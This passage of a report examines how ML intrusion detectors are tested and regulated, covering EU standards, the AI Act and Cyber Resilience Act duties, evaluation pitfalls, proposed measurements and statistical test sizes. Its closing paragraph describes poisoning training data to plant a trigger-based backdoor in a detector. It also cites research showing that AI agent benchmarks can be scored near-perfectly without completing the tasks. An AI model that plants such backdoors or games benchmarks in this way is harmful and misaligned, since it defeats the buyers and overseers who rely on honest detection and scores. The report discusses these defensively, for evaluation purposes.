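A tester could use this vocabulary to write a precise threat model, such as evasion by an attacker who controls only their own packets and can't query the detector. But the taxonomy is not a test procedure. NIST acknowledges that the field lacks reliable benchmarks and that published results on defences are often impossible to compare because researchers use different assumptions and methods.

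In Europe, different organisations work on robustness and on security. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the main committees. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the AI Act. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has a committee on protecting AI from attack and using AI to improve security.

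ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as TS 104 223 and later turned them into a European standard, EN 304 223. The requirements include threat modelling, protecting training data and testing before release. They concern how developers protect an AI system, so a detector could meet them and still miss most new attacks.

The CEN-CENELEC draft most relevant to robustness is prEN 18229-2. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, expects it to become the basic standard for assessing accuracy and robustness under the AI Act. The European Commission would first have to accept it as a harmonised standard, which would give companies that follow it a presumption of compliance with the law. The draft was still in development in December 2025. A separate draft, prEN 18282, covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*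 (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites delays in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

Few standards directly address how to measure robustness. Mavroyiannos and colleagues collected 886 published and draft standards from five committees and selected two for close study, parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029. Their project concerns AI in safety-critical devices, so they might have selected different standards for security products.

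### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that control critical infrastructure or select job applicants. Under Article 15, providers must design these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions, they must state each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples.

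The article directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It does not define an appropriate level or set a particular benchmark for vendors to pass.

AESIA's non-binding guide to the robustness duty gives the example of a system that identifies false reports made to the authorities. The tester randomly changes 5% of the words in a sample of reports and checks whether the classification remains stable. This is a reasonable test for accidental variation, but someone filing a false report would choose the words most likely to deceive the system.

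AESIA also recommends that a system be able to stop safely when it can no longer work within its limits. This follows a recital in the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. Stopping could be dangerous for an intrusion detector, because an attacker might push it outside its limits to leave the network unmonitored.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amended Act postpones them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and radio equipment.

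Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This could be a problem for products that need frequent retraining. The amending regulation's recital on the exemption does not specify whether new model weights count as a design change.

### Whether an intrusion detector is high-risk

A detector can count as high-risk under Annex III if it is a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, but recitals guide interpretation and don't have the force of articles. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, draft Commission guidelines make the same distinction between safety and cybersecurity components.

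The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, applies the distinction to an electricity grid. An AI system that monitors the grid's communication networks for intrusions and alerts security staff is not high-risk. The Commission specifies that this system is used only for cybersecurity and operates independently of the grid's control equipment. A fire-alarm control system in a cloud data centre is high-risk because it directly protects people and the building.

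The Commission counts a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. The same software could fit both descriptions, since an operator might check an anomaly before deciding whether to shut down part of the grid. A vendor would therefore need to describe the product's intended purpose carefully.

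A detector that responds automatically could mistake a harmless command for an attack and disconnect a substation. The amended definition of a safety component includes components whose failure endangers people or property, even if safety is not their purpose. The detector might meet this definition, although its vendor could argue that recital 55 excludes it because it serves only cybersecurity.

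Annex I provides another route to high-risk status. According to the European Commission, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must also require a third-party assessment. An intrusion detector built into a Wi-Fi router might qualify, because the list includes the Radio Equipment Directive. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports that an earlier Commission document interpreted the directive this way. The 2026 definition weakens that interpretation because it ties safety components to the health and safety of people or property. However, recital 55 mainly concerns critical infrastructure, so it does not settle the matter for radio equipment.

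A product that monitors employees could also be high-risk for reasons unrelated to infrastructure, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A vendor that sells an unusual-login detector as a way to judge staff would struggle to argue that it serves only cybersecurity.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, applies to hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Unlike the AI Act, it lists security products. Its Annex III divides "important" products into two classes by core function.

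| Product | Class | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds, removes or quarantines malware | I | Needed unless the manufacturer fully applies a suitable harmonised standard, common specification or certification scheme |
| Security information and event management (SIEM) systems, which collect and analyse logs | I | Same rule |
| Firewalls and systems for detecting or preventing intrusions | II | Generally required |

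Manufacturers of open-source products in either class can assess themselves if they publish the technical documentation. Manufacturers of other class II products usually go to a notified body, an organisation authorised by a member state to carry out such assessments. The body can examine a sample of the product or audit the manufacturer's quality system. As adopted, the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

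The assessment covers the security of the product itself. Manufacturers must assess risks, ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, protect its data from tampering, and provide security updates. The Act's essential requirements set no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms. An intrusion detector with encrypted updates, strong access controls and no known software flaws could meet them while missing most attacks.

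Some requirements might still affect the model. Protecting data from tampering could include protecting training data from poisoning. Evasion is harder to classify. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a reliable way to hide password guesses from a detector seems to fit. But researchers have published so many evasion methods that, if all of them counted, hardly any vendor could claim to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators will probably need to decide which detection failures count as flaws in the product.

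The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap for products that are also high-risk AI systems. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. According to the AI Act's *Recital 77*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this does not affect the requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a vendor cannot use a certificate of secure software to prove that the model inside is accurate.

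### One vendor's obligations

Suppose a vendor plans to start selling a neural intrusion detector in the EU in January 2028. Companies install it on their own servers, where it reads network flows and sends alerts to analysts. The vendor retrains the model every month and wants to advertise a detection rate of 99%.

The vendor must first complete the Cyber Resilience Act's procedure for class II products, in which a notified body examines evidence on matters such as access control, updates and vulnerability handling. The vendor does not have to show that the detector catches any particular share of attacks, such as 99%. A detector for an office network is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, in which case Article 15 does not require the vendor to demonstrate robustness either.

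An electricity company then asks for a version that also reads data from the grid's control equipment and recommends when to shut down a line. This version no longer serves only cybersecurity and is probably high-risk under Annex III. The vendor must document an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. For this use, however, the AI Act lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and authorities can later ask for the documentation.

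| Version | What the vendor must show | Who assesses it first | Required test of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | That the product itself is secure | A notified body | None |
| Grid, with advice on shutdowns | That the product itself is secure | A notified body | None |
| Grid, with advice on shutdowns | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | The vendor | No fixed test or pass mark |

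The vendor could use the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 to structure the last assessment. It might define the expected changes in traffic, set a limit on the drop in detection, test the system against altered and unseen attacks, and repeat the tests after each monthly update. An authority could challenge a weak limit, but neither the draft nor Article 15 contains a number to compare it with.

The outside assessor therefore examines the product's own security, while the vendor assesses how well it detects attacks. An office customer who wants evidence for the advertised 99% would have to request it separately, for example through a contract that requires a trial on the customer's own network or a test that complies with AMTSO's standard.

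## What a standard verification methodology would need to measure

Neither the standards nor European law specifies a test or a pass mark for detection, so buyers and testers have to decide for themselves what to measure. Each of the eight cases covers part of the problem.

| Case | System under test | Source of the data | Attacker | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Flow-based intrusion detectors | One week of scripted traffic on a laboratory network | Standard tools that make no attempt to hide | The detector can separate those tools from imitation office traffic |
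| RobustBench | Image classifiers | Public collections of pictures | A standard algorithm that may change each colour value by up to 8 | The training method resists that algorithm better than others do |
| 2026 experiment on altered and unseen attacks | Four intrusion detectors | A corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 | A program that alters 42 features, plus attack families absent from training | The detector recognises altered attacks, or particular new families, on that network |
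| TESSERACT | Android malware classifiers | Dated apps from a public archive | Malware developers with no interest in the classifier | The classifier loses accuracy slowly on that archive |
| Flood's proofs | A small neural network for intrusion detection | Rules that Flood wrote | Anyone whose traffic matches a rule | The network gives the required answer for every matching input |
| ATT&CK Evaluations | Commercial products | MITRE's test network | Testers who imitate known groups | The product reports those groups' known techniques |
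| Deception Benchmark | Language models that look for flaws in code | Generated code, selected for difficulty | None | The model can recognise effective safeguards in difficult code |
| ISO/IEC 24029, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act | The vendor's procedures, documents and product | The vendor | Whichever attackers the vendor considers | The vendor followed a procedure, or secured the product itself |

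None of these tests uses the buyer's own traffic, so none can measure how many false alarms the buyer would get. The share of attacks also varies, from 10% in the realistic TESSERACT test to about half in the Deception Benchmark, so their precision figures aren't comparable. For most of these tests, as with CIC-IDS2017, a bad result is more informative than a good one.

The cases differ most in their attackers. MITRE's testers run real attacks but do not adapt them. Flood's experiments and those in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* search for weaknesses in a particular detector, but the traffic they use might not work as an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack on DREBIN came closest to being both real and adaptive.

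### Ten common pitfalls

Most of the faults researchers have found in these tests fit one of the ten pitfalls listed in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a 2022 conference paper. Six reviewers checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for these pitfalls, and two reviewers assessed each paper independently. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study, gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present. The examples in the table come from the eight cases.

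| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | Denial-of-service attacks that all request one web page | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or unstable | Botnet labels on rejected connections | 10% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it would not have in practice | Random splits that mix past and future | 57% |
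| Spurious correlations | The model relies on accidents in the data | Time-to-live values that give attacks away | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | The tester tunes settings on the test data | Features chosen for their score on the test network | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | There is no comparison with a simple method | LUCID, which a forest with three features matches | 20% |
| Inappropriate measures | The measure hides what matters in practice | Plain accuracy when attacks are rare | 33% |
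| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | A false-positive rate of 1% presented as low | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody discusses how the system would work in practice | Detectors tested only on recorded traffic | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The test ignores attacks on the model itself | Malware classifiers tested without evasion | 17% |

Including partial cases, sampling bias affects 90% of the 30 papers and data snooping 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. The true shares may be higher, because the reviewers gave a paper the benefit of the doubt when its text was unclear. However, they chose papers that use machine learning prominently, so the sample is not random.

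Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied accepted that at least one pitfall might affect their own paper. Of those 49, 77% thought the base-rate fallacy was common in security papers, although the reviewers had found it fully present in only 10% of the papers they reviewed. The reviewers had defined the fallacy narrowly, as misreading results, and put poor choices of measure in a separate category.

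Arp and colleagues ran experiments in four areas to find out how much the pitfalls matter. For Android malware, they combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps, taken either from Chinese app markets or from Google Play. DREBIN detected 96.4% of the malware from the Chinese markets and 84.6% of the malware from Google Play, but plain accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points. One of DREBIN's five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so it had partly learned which store an app came from.

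VulDeePecker, a neural network for detecting vulnerable code, found 81.8% of the vulnerable samples at a false-positive rate of 2.9%. A simple linear model, 18 times smaller, found 96.3%. The dataset contains accidental clues, such as buffer sizes that occur almost only in safe code, and the network seems to have relied on combinations of them. The areas under the two models' ROC curves were 0.984 and 0.986, so comparing them by that measure would have missed a difference of more than 14 percentage points in detection.

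The largest effect was in programs that identify programmers by their coding style. The test data came from a programming contest in which many contestants reuse a personal template in every entry. When Arp and colleagues deleted the unused template code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. After the programs were retrained on files without that code, accuracy was only 6% to 7% lower than at the start, so they could learn real differences in style when the unused template code was absent.

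For intrusion detection, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that counts packets in ten-second windows and flags unusually high or low counts. On a recording of the Mirai botnet that Kitsune's developers had released, the rule detected 99.6% of the attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and Kitsune detected 88.2%. All harmless activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins, so almost any method would detect the attack. Arp and colleagues do not claim that counting packets would work on a real network. They chose all four examples to illustrate the pitfalls, so we cannot infer from them how much a typical published result is inflated.

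*Chasing Shadows* (2025) extends this work to language models, which bring new sources of error. For example, results can depend on how a prompt is worded, and models accessed through a provider's interface can behave unstably. The paper describes nine pitfalls and checks for them in all 72 papers centred on language models at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024.

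### Six measurements

There is no agreed way to avoid these pitfalls when testing a product. In April 2026, people from NIST, OWASP and other organisations that write security guidance met near Washington. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* that even basic matters were unsettled, including what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure.

Engineers in other fields have general procedures for measuring robustness. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes one from the French research programme Confiance.ai. An engineer states the largest acceptable change in a model's behaviour under a given disturbance, applies the disturbance to the test data and measures the change. If the change is slightly too large, the engineer can weaken the disturbance until the model passes, and so find how much it can tolerate. This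 works well for a camera that inspects welds, where the disturbance might be blur from vibration, because vibration does not adapt to the model. It works less well for security systems, because an attacker who fails with one change will try another.

This report bases the six measurements below on evidence from the eight cases and advice from Arp and colleagues. No standards body has adopted them as a set.

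| Measurement | Quantity | Data needed | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within an alert budget | Share of attacks detected when false alerts stay within the number the team can check | Several weeks of the site's own traffic, plus staged attacks | The detector works only at a threshold that produces too many alerts |
| New attacks and networks | Detection rate for each unseen family, and false-positive rate on each unfamiliar network | Attacks absent from training, and traffic from several networks | The detector recognises only old examples, or flags whatever is unfamiliar |
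| Decline over time | Monthly detection and false-positive rates without updates | Dated attacks and harmless activity, all newer than the training data | Accuracy fades before the next update |
| Adaptive attack | Share of working attacks that escape, with the queries, hours and money spent | A copy of the product and a network where testers can run attacks | A skilled person can get past the detector cheaply |
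| Effect on the whole system | Time from entry to containment, analyst hours per day, and harmful automatic responses | Staged intrusions with the usual staff on duty | Correct alerts arrive, but nobody acts on them in time |
| Behaviour after updates | Changes in the other measurements, and attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses | A fixed set of attacks, a fresh set, and recent local traffic | An update breaks something that used to work |

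The alert budget has to come first because it determines the threshold for all the other measurements. If a team can check B false alerts a day and the network produces N harmless events, the false-positive rate can be at most:

f = B / N

With 100 alerts and 10 million events, f is 1 in 100,000, the same as Axelsson's figure. To find the threshold, the buyer runs the product for a few weeks and picks the score that about 100 harmless events a day exceed. To exclude real attacks from that count, analysts need to check only the highest-scoring events, not all 10 million. They should then check the threshold on later traffic, because the false-positive rate can drift within days, as it did in Zaro's experiment.

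A buyer can't retrain a commercial product with one attack family left out. The vendor could do so under an independent tester's supervision, or the tester could use only attacks that first appeared after the vendor finished training. The report should give the result for each family, because the averages in Zaro's experiment hid very large differences between families. On an unfamiliar network, testers should let the product complete its normal set-up period, then measure how many false alerts remain and how much labelling the set-up required.

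When measuring decline, testers have to freeze the threshold as well as the model. Otherwise, someone could keep the detection rate steady by lowering the threshold each month, and the decline would appear only as extra false alerts. The test should last longer than the usual interval between updates, since some customers install updates late. Testers should also wait until the labels stop changing before publishing scores.

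*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends giving an adaptive attacker full knowledge of the system where possible. Every altered attack must still work. A success rate alone is not very informative, because a skilled attacker with unlimited time will get past almost any detector. According to Goldman, NIST's Apostol Vassilev described the goal as an equilibrium in which attackers find new exploits difficult and costly. A useful result might therefore be that half the attacks evaded detection after 200 queries and two days of work. The number of features the attacker had to change is a poor measure of effort, as the hardened version of DREBIN showed.

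The effect on the whole system depends on people as well as software. If a team can check 100 alerts a day and the product raises 110, the queue grows by ten a day. After a month, 300 alerts are waiting and each new one waits three days, by which time an intruder may have copied the company's data. A test that scores only the detector would still count that intrusion as detected. Testers should also stage some intrusions without the product, because a capable team might have found the intruders anyway.

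An update can make a system miss attacks it used to detect, even if its overall detection rate improves. Suppose one version detects 90 of 100 test attacks and its successor detects 92. The successor might detect the same 90 plus two more, or it might detect ten new ones and miss eight that the old version caught. If those eight are all attacks on the company's login server, the update may have made the company less safe. Language models can change even more between versions. In AWS's benchmark, for example, GPT-5.5 raised more false alarms than GPT-5.4.

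### Two invented detectors

Suppose a company is choosing between two detectors, Alder and Birch. In a shuffled benchmark where 20% of the flows are attacks, Alder detects 99.9% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and Birch detects 96% with one of 0.05%. Alder's F1 is 0.998 and Birch's is 0.979, so Alder looks like the better purchase.

The company's network produces 10 million events a day, and its analysts can check 100 false alerts a day. At the benchmark thresholds, Alder would raise about 10,000 false alerts a day and Birch about 5,000. The company therefore increases both thresholds until neither product exceeds 100 false alerts a day. It also hires a tester to stage 100 attacks.

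| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the benchmark | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| Known attacks detected, out of 60 | 36 | 51 |
| Attacks redesigned by the tester, out of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Attacks from new families, out of 20 | 2 | 8 |
| All staged attacks detected, out of 100 | 42 | 71 |
| False alerts a day at the start | 100 | 100 |
| False alerts a day after three months | 600 | 150 |

Alder could lose its lead if it had learned accidental patterns, such as the size of the one web page that every attack in the benchmark requested. On the company's network, it scores the nightly backup as high as many real attacks, so a threshold that stops alerts for the backup also stops alerts for those attacks. Birch misses some easy attacks in the benchmark, but almost all of its highest scores go to real attacks.

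If the network has 100 attacks a day in the same mix, Alder's precision is 42 in 142, or 30%, and Birch's is 71 in 171, or 42%. Three months later, checking Alder's false alerts at one minute each takes ten hours a day, compared with two and a half for Birch. Birch is the better purchase for this company, although it still misses 29 attacks in 100. A company with many more analysts could set a lower threshold, where Alder might be the better choice.

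### How many trials a claim needs

Some of these differences are better supported than others. Birch detected eight attacks from new families, and Alder detected two. If the two products were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in 15. The overall difference, 71 against 42, is much too large to be due to chance, as long as the 100 attacks are reasonably independent.

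False-alarm claims need far more data. If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the probability that n independent harmless events produce no false alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The largest rate they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so:

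f ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 events without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is at most 1 in 100,000. If some false alarms occur, they need more events to support the same limit.

| False alarms in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474,000 |
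| 5 | 10.5 / n | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 17.0 / n | 1.70 million |

The shortest test is also the most likely to fail a detector that meets the limit. A detector with a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 300,000 events. The same detector would pass a test of 1.7 million events that permits ten false alarms about 76% of the time. Testers should choose the length and the permitted number of false alarms in advance, because a vendor who can stop the test at a favourable moment can make a bad detector pass.

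The calculation assumes independent events, but events on a network come in groups. If a backup program opens 50 similar connections, the detector will probably flag all of them or none. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of events in a group and ρ is the correlation between events in the same group. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 10.8, so the test needs about 3.2 million events instead of 300,000.

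Even that is less than a day's traffic on a network with 10 million events a day, where 300,000 events take only 43 minutes. But a 43-minute test on a quiet afternoon would miss any false alarms caused by the nightly backup, the monthly payroll or the next software update. For these, a day is a better unit than an event. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one day in ten brings a flood of false alarms, a company needs 29 days without one, however many events it records.

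Detection claims are subject to the same limits but rest on far fewer trials. To show that a product misses fewer than 5% of attacks, a tester has to stage 59 independent attacks, and the product has to catch them all. Repeated runs of the same password-guessing tool would not count as independent. If each of the six attack families in Zaro's experiment counts as one trial, even catching every unseen family would show only that a detector would probably recognise at least 61% of families. That conclusion would also require the six to be a random sample of the families that attackers will use, which they are not.

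### Cost, private data and tuning to the test

The alert-budget test takes fairly little labor. Checking 100 alerts a day for four weeks at one minute each takes about 47 hours per product, so one analyst could compare two products in two to three weeks of work. Staged intrusions and adaptive attacks cost far more because they need skilled people, but an independent tester can run them once per product and share the results with many buyers. Updates are harder to handle because nobody can commission weeks of skilled attack on a product that changes every month. Testers could repeat the automated measurements after every update, and the manual attack once a year or after a major change. Buyers would still be exposed for months if an update introduced a weakness that only a manual attack would find.

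Companies have good reasons to keep their traffic private, but they can run the detector on their own machines and publish only counts. Outsiders then cannot check the labels as Engelen and colleagues did with CIC-IDS2017. Researchers might also work inside a company that operates networks. A project with supervisors at two Danish universities invites students, on its page *Datasets*, to help build datasets and validate them against real network conditions with the company TDC NET. A dataset from one operator would not represent every office, so it could supplement a local trial but not replace it.

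Vendors can tune their products to any standard test. Arp and colleagues warn that this happens with public datasets even when nobody cheats, because researchers gradually learn what works on them and build it into new methods. They recommend adding experiments on more recent data. A trial on the buyer's own traffic is less vulnerable to tuning because the vendor has not seen that traffic before. If the vendor then adjusts the product to raise fewer false alarms at that site without missing more attacks, the buyer benefits. Tuning to the staged attacks is a greater danger, so testers should keep those attacks secret. They should also replace them regularly, because a vendor who can keep submitting new versions against the same attacks will eventually learn what they are.

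### *No Security Meter for AI*

*No Security Meter for AI* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, that no set of scores can measure security. The paper, from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research organisation in Virginia, compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry relied on penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. Over the following decades, software companies moved on to examining source code and designs, and eventually to standards for the development process, such as the Building Security In Maturity Model.

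In announcing the paper, BIML (2026) quotes co-author Gary McGraw, who calls penetration testing a "badness-ometer" because it can show that a system is bad, but its best possible result is "who knows?". He considers benchmark scores for AI security even worse. BIML argues that publication often contaminates benchmarks and that they tend to measure narrow performance. It cites UC Berkeley research which found that it was possible to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent AI agent benchmarks without completing a single task. BIML also distinguishes being good at security tasks from being secure.

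McGraw made a similar argument two years earlier in *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), where he criticised the idea that testers can try known attacks on a new system, find nothing and declare it secure. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended BIML's paper as a "good report" in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026) but added no arguments of his own.

BIML recommends using benchmarks only to compare models on specific tasks, never as security ratings. It also wants organisations to invest in process, control where their training data come from, and study what happens inside models.

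Much of this is right, and the six measurements are compatible with it. They give a buyer several results to weigh rather than one combined rating, and good results do not prove that a system is secure. The distinction between performing security tasks and being secure matters less for intrusion detectors than for AI systems in general, because buyers pay for a detector to perform a security task. A detection rate measures performance on that task directly, though a rate measured on one network may not hold on another. BIML's warning applies fully to resistance to evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, which concerns the detector's own security.

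The Berkeley result shows that eight benchmarks are badly designed, but it does not justify the broader claim that benchmarks cannot measure what AI systems can do. AutoAttack and the time-ordered malware tests both exposed inflated scores. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of a neighbouring field, argues that risk management, probabilistic metrics and measurement theory can make benchmarks much more valid and useful.

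Evidence about process has the same weakness as the standards, since a vendor can comply and still sell a poor detector. BIML's own priorities include finding out which assurance activities reliably reduce risk. That requires comparing systems built with and without each activity. For detectors, researchers would need to measure detection, false alarms and resistance to attack.

Some faults are almost impossible to find by testing. Someone could poison a detector's training data so that the detector ignores any flow with one particular combination of packet sizes. It would behave normally on everything else, and a tester who didn't know the combination could run millions of flows without using it. Records of who supplied the training data and who could change it would give a buyer a better chance of discovering the problem than another round of staged attacks.
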